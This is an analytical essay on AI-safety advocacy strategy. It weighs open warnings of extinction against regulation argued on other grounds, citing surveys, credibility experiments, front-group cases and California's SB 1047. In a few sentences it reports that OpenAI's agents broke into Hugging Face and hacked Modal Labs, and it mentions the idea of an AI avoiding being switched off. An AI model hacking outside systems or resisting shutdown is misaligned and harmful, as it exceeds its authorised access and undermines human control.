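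In October 2025 the institute organised a much bolder statement. Its signatories want superintelligence prohibited until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. *cheat sheet*, a guide for citizens who meet legislators, lists more than 136,000 signatures, compared with 695 scientists and notable figures for the 2023 statement. The larger number is better evidence of public support than of expert opinion.

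The next warning came from employees of the leading AI companies, who published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A copy of the list made that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the total soon passed 1,200. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark and Chris Olah among the signatories.

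The employees see a real risk that AI will advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces and endorses the full text of their letter, which does not mention extinction. The employees ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down, but they don't ask anyone to use those tools yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they call for neither a stop nor a pause.

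None of these documents is a call for a ban signed mainly by experts. In 2023, experts and company heads warned of extinction but asked for no particular law. Most of the 2025 signatories, who asked for a ban, are members of the public. The 2026 signatories know the technology best, but their request was cautious. A direct advocate such as ControlAI can quote all of them accurately, but it has to make its own case for a ban.

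Some legislators have already adopted the employees' language. On 4 September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws told the companies in a letter that coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). These lawmakers were already concerned about AI safety, but they can now repeat the warning to colleagues who would not have read it.

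### Warnings from people who sell AI

Warnings from company heads are harder to trust because the companies may profit from them. On the day the 2023 statement appeared, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the statement was a marketing ploy. Investors who hear that a product could end the world may conclude that it is very powerful. In an interview that October, cited in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), Andrew Ng, the founder of the research group Google Brain, accused big technology companies of lying about the danger. He thought they wanted rules that would burden competitors who give their models away. Politicians have since made the same charge against Anthropic.

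A claim is weaker evidence when the person making it has a motive to exaggerate, though it may still be true. A company head who wanted publicity might have signed the statement whether or not he was afraid. He also gave up almost nothing by signing, because nobody who signed promised to stop building AI.

Actions that cost money are more convincing. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its model training, and Altman said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even this leaves the motive unclear, because a slowdown that applied to every company would protect the leaders from rivals who were catching up.

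García Martínez answers the suspicion of hype by pointing to people with less to gain, such as Hinton and the employees who were willing to give up their shares. She also mentions Bengio, a university professor, and several members of OpenAI's safety teams who resigned after losing trust in the company. This is a good reply to the charge of marketing, since people trying to promote a company are unlikely to give up a fortune to do it.

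The resignations show that these people are sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. The number of researchers who stayed also matters. Suppose one AI researcher in a hundred would resign in alarm even if the danger were slight. Companies with 3,000 researchers between them would then have 30 such resignations, far more than an advocate needs for a briefing. Most of the people who resigned had also read the same arguments and worked with the same colleagues, so a politician shouldn't treat each resignation as independent evidence of the danger.

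Advocates can also choose messengers whom people trust more. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reports a poll in which the trusted sources of guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies, nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists. One in five people trusted nobody. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it had a stake in the results, but other research has found that people trust university scientists more than privately funded ones. This suggests that an advocate should mention Bengio before Altman. By contrast, the citizens' guide lists the odds of catastrophe given by Anthropic's chief executive among the "key stats to drop".

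### Experts who disagree

A legislator can also find an expert who thinks the whole subject is overblown. Estimates of how common such experts are depend heavily on how researchers word the question.

A 2023 survey asked 2,778 AI researchers to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Direct advocates like this kind of result because few people would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

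O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for such probabilities. They think doing so treats researchers as if they could see the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In June and July 2024, they instead asked each researcher what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, and 7% named jobs.

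These results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Another 4% of the answers in the 2024 survey were about alignment and control, or whether AI will follow human values and stay under human direction. Someone who fears superintelligence might well have given that answer. If the two groups don't overlap, their combined share equals the share who worried most about jobs.

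Both surveys also come from people with a view on the matter. An organisation focused on existential risk ran the 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% as a corrective to that focus, and they think researchers see AI as a normal technology. They invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who began the questionnaire. The final analysis includes 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited, and nobody knows whether the other 96% are more or less worried.

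Experts on machine learning are not necessarily experts on AI catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a small survey of 111 AI experts, in which 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Reading the arguments might make them worry more, but people who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it. Advocates therefore shouldn't tell policymakers that sceptics are unconcerned only because they don't know the arguments.

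Voters seem to accept the experts' 2023 statement more readily than some students do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement's wording in July 2023, while about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Agreeing with the statement takes little conviction, as the poor performance of extinction in the message tests shows.

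Experts can also lose credibility when their predictions fail. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years. Hospitals continued to need radiologists, so a sceptical legislator can fairly ask why Hinton's judgement about superintelligence should be better. Kokotajlo's current median estimate for when AI research will be fully automated is already later than the year in the title of *AI 2027*. The 2023 statement is safer to quote because it contains no predictions.

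Sceptics can misjudge the future too. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, 76% of whom thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AI with general human-level abilities. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Automating AI research isn't quite the same as reaching general human-level abilities, and the companies may be wrong, but a legislator who relied on the sceptical majority would have had little warning of it.

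### Arguing outside one's field

Advocates who argue for regulation on other grounds face a different danger, because those fields already have specialists who can correct them. Samin's example was the campaign page about hackers bringing down the internet, and society with it. Governments employ many network security specialists, and any of them could have told a minister what the page got wrong. The minister might then have doubted whatever else the campaigners said about AI, including the parts they understood.

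Part of that prediction now looks more accurate than Samin might have expected. According to Axios, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. But society did not collapse, and an advocate who predicted a series of serious break-ins would now look much wiser than one who predicted the end of the internet.

People can sometimes correct a published claim without being experts in the subject. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google planned in Chile could use more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. Andy Masley, a blogger who is not a hydrologist, worked out that a confusion over units had made the comparison about a thousand times too high. Hao acknowledged the error. She has written about the industry's local effects for years and was not using water as a pretext, but a data-centre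 lobbyist can now cite her mistake against anyone who mentions water, including Ben and Ana.

Claims about job losses are no easier to defend. If an advocate says that AI has destroyed a certain number of jobs, an economist may ask how many of them the same firms would have cut anyway. To answer, the advocate needs to know what happened at similar firms that didn't adopt AI.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recommends answering questions outside her competence by telling the politician "this isn't my area of expertise, so take it with a pinch of salt". She thinks careful speech disarms legislators because they are so used to confident lobbyists. Ana could say this about the aquifer and then return to her main subject. Ben would find it harder, since the aquifer is the only thing he has come to talk about, but he could still quote the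 state's own water engineers, relying on other people's authority as ControlAI does.

Direct advocates are less exposed to this sort of correction, partly because their claims are harder to check. An engineer can measure water use, but nobody can yet measure how a superintelligence would behave, so even a poor argument about it may go unrefuted in a meeting. A legislator who has noticed this may reasonably give such arguments less weight.

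### Does advocacy damage a scientist's standing?

Many scientists avoid campaigning because they fear for their reputations. *Advocacy*, which reports interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear of losing the public's trust from the fear of losing colleagues' respect. Experiments have mostly tested whether campaigning reduces the public's trust in scientists.

John Kotcher and colleagues published the best-known experiment on whether advocacy harms scientists' credibility in 2017. Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, describes how 1,235 Americans read a short biography of Dave Wilson, an invented scientist who appeared either as a climate researcher or as a television station's chief meteorologist. Each participant then read one of six Facebook posts in his name. The mildest reported a new measurement of carbon dioxide. Others described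 the risks of climate change, weighed two policies or called for action in general. The two strongest advocated a specific policy, either limits on power plant emissions or more nuclear power plants.

Wilson's credibility suffered only when he advocated nuclear power. Still, according to Climate Access' *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, readers of some of the stronger posts thought he was more influenced by his politics and keener to persuade them.

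Kotcher and colleagues suggest that readers may have suspected Wilson of using climate change as an excuse to expand nuclear power. If so, the appearance of a pretext hurt him, which would be a bad sign for Carla. But just over half of Americans opposed new nuclear plants at the time, and readers may simply have thought less of him for supporting something they disliked. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

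It also left out some of the activities that worry scientists most, including newspaper articles, rallies and civil disobedience, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. In a commentary reported in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to take them as permission to say anything they liked. *Does climate activism undermine scientific credibility?* (Reynolds, 2024) describes a later study by Ronald Friedman, which found that joining climate protests did not undermine researchers' credibility among students.

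*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment from late 2015 in which 2,453 Americans read a newspaper article by Dr Wilson on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some versions gave only information, while others added a mild or a controversial proposal. The mild proposals never harmed his credibility, and for weather and climate they raised it by almost 0.3 points on an eight-point scale. The controversial proposals had mixed effects. Proposing that every American be required to have a flu shot lowered his credibility by 0.38 points, while proposing restrictions on coastal building raised it by 0.26.

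Beall and colleagues think the flu proposal may have offended people because it affected everyone's body, whereas the coastal rule affected only the few who own land by the sea. A ban on superintelligence would restrict a handful of companies, so it is probably more like the coastal rule. An age check for every chatbot user could annoy more people, even though child safety is a far more popular theme.

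### Trust in competence and trust in motive

Listeners can believe that an expert knows the subject and still doubt that the expert is on their side. With AI scientists this is common. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked American adults to rate statements about scientists from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

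| Scientists in this field... | AI, 2025 | Climate, 2023 | Science in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| are competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| are trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |

Americans rate AI scientists almost as highly as other scientists for competence, but much lower for trustworthiness and shared values. The list of signatories therefore helps direct advocates less than it might seem to, because it shows competence, which people already grant, and the names of company heads do nothing to reduce suspicion about motives. Liberals and conservatives agree much more about AI scientists than about climate scientists. The gap between their ratings was 0.28 points for AI scientists in 2025 and 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023, so AI scientists may still get a hearing from both parties.

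Perceived motives seem to matter a great deal to credibility. Participants in the experiment by Beall and colleagues trusted Wilson more if they thought he wanted to serve the public, and less if they thought he was promoting himself. Trust was never lower among those who thought he wanted to persuade them. Beall and colleagues randomly assigned the articles but not the beliefs about his motives, so people who already liked Wilson may have thought better of his motives. *There is not one public* also cites research in which support for scientists' influence on policy rises when people think the scientists are motivated by the public interest.

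However, two experiments in *Values in environmental research* suggest that scientists who disclose their values can lose some credibility with the public. The effect depended on whether the listener shared those values and whether the scientist was summarising research or recommending a policy. Almost every senator shares Ana's wish for humanity to survive, so she may lose less credibility by disclosing her concern than a scientist would by disclosing a partisan commitment.

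Research on AI researchers as messengers has barely begun. In the experiment on AI's energy use, whether the speaker was a scientist or a journalist made little difference. In April 2026, Zhang gave 635 Chinese adults information about AI risks from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. Zhang published the raw data in June as *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). Neither experiment involved legislators, who can question a messenger and check who pays them.

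The most relevant evidence for choosing between the strategies is an older experiment by Anna Rabinovich and colleagues, described by Beall and colleagues. Some participants came to believe that climate scientists generally want to inform people, and others that they want to persuade people. Each group trusted a scientist more when the message matched what the group expected. If legislators react the same way, a ControlAI lobbyist would lose little trust by pushing hard, because a politician who agrees to the meeting expects a campaigner. An advocate who presents herself as a neutral analyst of water use would lose trust if she showed any sign of campaigning for something else.

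## What happens when an unstated aim is discovered

Suppose the senate committee approves the cap Ben asked for, and a week later a reporter finds his old essay on extinction. His figures on the aquifer are as accurate as before, but the senators now have a different idea of why he presented them, and they may wonder what else he left out.

### How exposure does damage

The senators will probably first go back over what Ben told them. If he offered to accept a slightly larger data centre in return for a stricter deadline, what seemed like a reasonable compromise at the hearing now looks like a trade calculated to slow AI down the most.

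The senators may then trust Ben less, even on subjects where he hid nothing. Most senators can't check an estimate of groundwater, so they relied on him to pick his numbers fairly. Knowing that he left out his main reason for coming, they may think he might also have left out measurements that weakened his case.

The suspicion can spread to his allies. A water charity that testified on the same day will have to say whether it knew about the essay, and it will look complicit if it did or careless if it didn't.

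Opponents of the cap can also now argue, without knowing anything about water, that "this was never about the aquifer." That charge is hard to answer in one sentence. It is a poor argument against the cap, because the witness's motives do not affect how fast the aquifer drains. But a busy senator who cannot judge the evidence may reasonably treat those motives as a clue to its quality, and a senator who already wanted to vote no now has an excuse.

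### How likely discovery is

Nobody can tell from known cases how often unstated aims are discovered, because the aims that stayed hidden aren't among them. There is still reason to expect a high rate for people who fear extinction from AI, because many have written about that fear under their own names, and Trippenbach and colleagues published the plan to start with the issues of jobs and children.

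The risk of discovery also adds up over time. If an advocate has a 10% chance of discovery each year, the chance is 27% over three years and 41% over five. For an advocate who hopes to strengthen the law later, discovery is close to certain, because asking for a stronger law will reveal the larger concern.

Samin wrote in *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* that a plan is bad if it stops working when the people you want to befriend read a newspaper article about Luddites infiltrating the political elite because they fear the Terminator.

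### Politico and the congressional fellows

In October 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that a foundation called Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had long worried that AI could threaten human survival. It paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which it had effectively created in 2022. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led the Senate's work on AI legislation under Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

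David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to hide who was behind the fellows. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that seemed independent. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

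Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. Politico then quoted a 2022 document that said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

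Much of this came from web pages that Horizon and Open Philanthropy had published themselves, including the fellows' biographies. Anyone who looked could find out about the funding, but most people who dealt with the fellows probably didn't look. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, still complained that "it's all kind of hidden".

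The critics also suspected a commercial motive, which they saw as worse than fear of extinction. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts funded by the foundation would push for compulsory licences, which would protect the leading companies from competition. Moskovitz said that any profit from Anthropic would go to his philanthropic work, and Open Philanthropy's spokesman argued that such rules would burden the largest companies most. Raji's objection to licences applies whoever proposes them, but the financial ties made it much easier to believe that somebody wanted them for the wrong reasons.

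One person in the Politico article, Jeff Alstott of the think tank RAND, had tried both secrecy and openness. In April 2023 he emailed a licensing proposal to several people and asked them to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. RAND explained that the draft wasn't final, but the request only gave Politico something to report. In September he told a Senate subcommittee openly about existential risks from AI, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

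The suspicion spread within days, when Fortune (2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence across Washington", a stronger charge than most of Politico's evidence supported. A week after Politico's report, Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported on several other new organisations, most of them linked to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement to which Open Philanthropy belonged. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, retold it as a story about a left-wing billionaire's organisation. The foundation's grants were still news nearly three years later, when Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, pointed out that Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, funds Redwood Research, one of the organisations that investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

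Politicians reacted much more mildly. Heinrich's office told Politico that it benefited from fellows with a wide range of experience, and the Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full-time. Several offices played down the fellows' influence, but none that answered promised to send one away. Seven months later, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published the AI roadmap with Schumer, and in it they still asked committees to examine the risks of human-level AI. The exposure did not stop them from addressing the subject, though it may have led other offices to turn down Horizon fellows. An office that quietly decides not to take a fellow leaves no public record.

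### An open fear described as a strategy

The Politico story combined undisclosed funding with a suspected motive. In October 2025, Sacks attacked Anthropic over a fear that Clark had published himself. Clark's essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks answered that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture here means that a company gets rules written to suit itself and hurt its rivals. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was damaging startups.

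Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the Trump administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Dario Amodei rejected the charge and stressed his agreement with Vance. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025).

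Clark was very open about his fear, but Sacks was accusing him of using fear to make money. An advocate can't answer that accusation by being more candid about extinction. Evidence about financial motives would help, such as support for a rule that would cost Anthropic more than it costs startups. ControlAI is less vulnerable to this accusation because it doesn't sell AI, though the Politico case shows that a nonprofit can face it over a donor's investments.

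Candour still left Anthropic in a better position than Ben would be. Sacks had no concealed document to reveal, and nobody who had worked with Anthropic on regulation could claim to have just learned that its founders were afraid of AI. The argument was about whether the fear was justified and who would profit from the rules. Those are fair questions to ask a company, and they would have come up anyway.

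### A children's coalition with an undisclosed sponsor

A case from early 2026 involved child safety, so it is closer to the strategy that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. The sponsor was OpenAI, which had a commercial interest in the rules.

In 2025, lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed a Californian bill on chatbots and children. Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, had co-sponsored the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that October, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then promoted competing ballot measures. On 9 January 2026, they merged the measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and Common Sense Media (2026) announced OpenAI's support.

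The committee campaigning for the measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, was less open when it looked for allies. OpenAI had pledged it $10 million and was its only funder as of April, according to Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. In March the coalition asked child-safety groups to endorse proposals such as age verification and limits on advertising to children. Many of the emails did not make OpenAI's role clear, according to *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge*, a French account based on reporting by the San Francisco Standard. Some of the groups' leaders discovered OpenAI's role only after the coalition had announced itself publicly.

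At least two members left the coalition. Josh Golin, who runs the children's group Fairplay, found out about OpenAI's funding before joining and declined. One organiser told the Standard, "I don't want to say they're outright lying," but called the emails "pretty misleading", according to Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*. The organiser is describing what Ben did, and resents it even without calling it a lie. The coalition and an OpenAI executive replied that they were fighting for the country's strictest AI safety law for children.

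As with Horizon, the connection was on the public record. A form that OpenAI (2026) filed with the state in January gives the committee's name as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI". The child-safety groups could have looked it up, but people don't usually search state filings before answering a friendly email about protecting children, so this kind of disclosure mainly helps journalists afterwards.

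The measure's critics also objected to its content. In March EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined other groups in asking OpenAI to withdraw it. They thought its protections were too narrow and it would limit families' ability to sue. Knowing the sponsor helps here, because an AI company has an obvious reason to want fewer lawsuits. If the groups had discovered an advocate who feared extinction, they would have learned that their ally wanted stricter rules than those proposed. Some would have minded less, though they would have had the same reason to complain about the emails.

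Work on child-safety legislation continued, and on 28 August OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom under its own name to support Senate Bill 1119, which covers children's use of companion chatbots. The exposure drove away some of the coalition's allies, but it did not discredit the cause or stop OpenAI from lobbying for it.

A company's own employees can also press it to say what it is funding. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that spends on elections. Employees challenged OpenAI about its links to the committee in May 2026, and on 1 June the company said publicly that it did not direct the committee's work. But the head of an affiliated group had told a reporter that OpenAI was one of his four funders, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Both OpenAI and the committee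 deny that OpenAI gave any money. The affiliated group doesn't have to disclose its donors, so the denials are unlikely to end the suspicion.

### Experiments with front groups

A front group campaigns under its own name while hiding whose interests it serves. *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) tested what happens when people find out. It used three real groups with appealing names, such as the National Wetlands Coalition, which opposed federal limits on building in wetlands and had Exxon-Mobil among its sponsors.

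The participants were 204 American students, each of whom began by supporting the regulation that their assigned group opposed. They took part once a week for four weeks. In the first week they rated the policy, the group and its sponsor. In the second, some read a general warning about front groups while the others read an article on an unrelated subject. They read the group's press release in the third week, and in the fourth a news story that exposed the sponsor and the group's real aims. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

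| | At the start | After the press release | After exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for regulation | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Credibility of the group | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Credibility of the sponsor | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |

The press release lowered support for regulation by about a quarter of a point and made the group more credible. Exposure then took the group's credibility to 0.6 points below where it had started, and the sponsor's to 0.5 points below. Support for regulation returned almost to its starting level. If Ben's case followed this pattern, exposure would erase most of the support he had won for the cap without turning people against it, but it would leave him less credible than if he had never spoken.

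Even that may overstate how well exposure undoes persuasion. Among the 88 students who had not read the warning, support for regulation fell from 5.51 to 5.13 and recovered only to 5.27, little more than a third of the drop. The students who had read the warning ended slightly above where they began. Pfau and colleagues report no separate test of the recovery among unwarned students, and the group was small, but the message seems to have kept some of its effect. Opponents who expect a campaign to hide its aims therefore have reason to warn legislators before it starts.

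The participants were students who had to read every message. The researchers measured their reactions immediately after the news story, and the damage to the group's credibility might have faded within a month. The study had no comparison group that skipped the news story, so some of the recovery in opinion may have occurred because the press release's effect wore off.

An experiment on astroturfing, in which a sponsor disguises its campaign as a spontaneous movement of ordinary citizens, found a similar split between trust and persuasion. People who read astroturf websites trusted them less but still became more doubtful about climate science, according to DeSmog's *The Science of Astroturfing* (2011). Naming ExxonMobil as the funder made little difference, although some participants may not have known what to conclude from the name.

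Exposure can also hurt groups that did nothing wrong. *Poisoning the Well: How Astroturfing Harms Trust in Advocacy Organizations* reports two experiments in which people learned that a local advocacy organisation was really a front for a company or a think tank. The discovery damaged trust in advocacy groups in general. If the same is true of AI advocacy, ControlAI has a practical reason to object when other groups conceal their aims, because it could lose trust whenever one of them is caught.

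Sonya Grier and a colleague asked 160 students about companies' charitable programmes, which usually benefit the company too. According to *The Perception of Deception* in MIT Sloan Management Review, the students suspected deception only when they were told about the charitable aims but not the profit. They could accept that a company wanted to make money, provided the company admitted it. This supports Ana's approach over Ben's, though findings about choosing products may not apply to voting on bills.

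Advocates who disclose that they fear extinction from AI may prevent the damage of being found out later, but they may not earn extra trust. In an Irish survey experiment by Crepaz, participants who received information about lobbying did not trust interest groups any more than those who received none.

### When a court rejects the stated reason

No policy in the AI cases clearly failed because a motive was exposed. The best-known American example of such a failure comes from the census. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Documents from the lawsuits that followed showed that Ross had wanted the question long before the Justice Department asked for it, and that his staff had looked for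 a department willing to request it.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that this reason seemed contrived and sent the matter back to Ross's department. It also found that the question was lawful in principle and that Ross could reasonably have chosen to ask it. He was free to try again with a better explanation, but the printing deadline was close, and the administration gave up and held the census without the question.

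Chief Justice Roberts also wrote that a court may not reject an official's stated reason merely because the official might have had other reasons. That protects officials in Ben's position, who give one real reason and leave out another. Ross lost because the evidence suggested that voting rights had played no real part in his decision, which would make them a pretext, like Carla's aquifer.

The ruling applies to officials because federal law requires agencies to explain their decisions and lets courts check those explanations. Lobbyists have to report their clients and spending, but they don't have to explain their reasons, and nobody can overturn a statute because a witness like Carla didn't care about water. Courts also rarely examine why legislators voted for an ordinary law.

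Sympathetic officials face a greater danger in court. Suppose the head of a water agency fears superintelligence and restricts data centres to slow AI down, but cites only the need to protect the aquifer. If emails show that water had nothing to do with the decision, a court could set the restriction aside even if the aquifer does need protection. An advocate who encourages an official to act this way puts the policy at risk.

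### Do politicians mind?

The commenter who defended the faint mixture in 2023 may be right that advocates worry too much about seeming dishonest. Politicians build majorities from people with different motives, and they know that lobbyists choose whichever argument suits the listener. On this view, a senator who learns about Ben's essay won't be bothered, since many of the other witnesses that day also had reasons they didn't mention.

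The AI cases partly support this. The Senate offices that answered Politico did not condemn Horizon, and OpenAI was still able to write to the governor about child safety a few months after the coalition story. Soares says that hiding the concern about extinction has already backfired "on various occasions", but he gives no examples there.

However, OpenAI is a poor guide to what would happen to a small nonprofit. Legislators will keep meeting a company whose products millions of their constituents use, whether or not they trust it. They have much less reason to meet a campaign group whose claims they no longer trust. Heinrich and his colleagues also worked with their fellows and found them useful, whereas Ben is a stranger offering one page of figures.

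The child-safety groups minded more than the politicians did. A legislator who votes for the cap has a record to defend and can say the cap was needed to protect the aquifer. A charity that lends its name to a campaign risks its reputation, and if it learns that the campaign misled it, leaving is the easiest way to protect that reputation. The model with invented numbers treated exposure as a single loss of two points. This evidence suggests that most of that loss would come from allies and later campaigns, and less from the legislators who have already voted.

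## Bills argued on catastrophic grounds and on other grounds

Voting for a bill commits a legislator more than signing a statement does, because a law costs somebody money and the legislator has to defend it. Since 2024, American legislatures have decided on several AI bills justified by the risk of catastrophe and on others justified by harm to children. Most of the catastrophe bills concern disasters that would kill dozens or hundreds of people. Their sponsors asked colleagues to accept a much weaker claim than ControlAI's, so these bills are weak evidence about how a legislature responds to a warning of extinction.

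### SB 1047 and its veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its purpose was to prevent "critical harms", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). In the final text, these harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included crimes on that scale by a model acting with little human oversight.

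Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would turn the large companies' existing promises into law, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The bill's text doesn't mention extinction. But one of the three groups behind it was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose sister organisation had published the one-sentence statement on extinction the year before, so anyone curious could easily find the concern about extinction.

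California's SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely, as Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* reports. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* also lists safety protocols, annual audits and a duty to report incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

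Wiener softened the bill as it moved through the legislature. Under one draft on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation, developers were to work out whether they could make a "positive safety determination", ruling out dangerous capabilities in advance. Another draft there let them claim a "limited duty exemption" instead. The final bill contained neither. In August 2024, after criticism from Anthropic and others, Wiener removed the criminal penalties for lying to the state and replaced a proposed agency with a smaller board. He also stopped the attorney general from seeking penalties until a company's conduct had caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

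Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI and Meta stayed opposed. In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta's Rob Sherman predicted that the bill would make AI less safe and endanger the freely shared models that startups rely on. The Assembly still passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly vote was six short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

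Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by their size. He thought smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous, while the bill would impose strict rules on even the most basic functions of large models. The public might therefore get "a false sense of security". He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that it might have to act without Congress. He also noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days.

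That last remark is good evidence for arguing from familiar harms. In the same month, the same governor signed bills on deepfakes and other recognised problems and rejected the one about catastrophe. But the bills he signed also asked much less of the largest AI companies, so the difference in outcome may have had nothing to do with the grounds on which the bills were argued.

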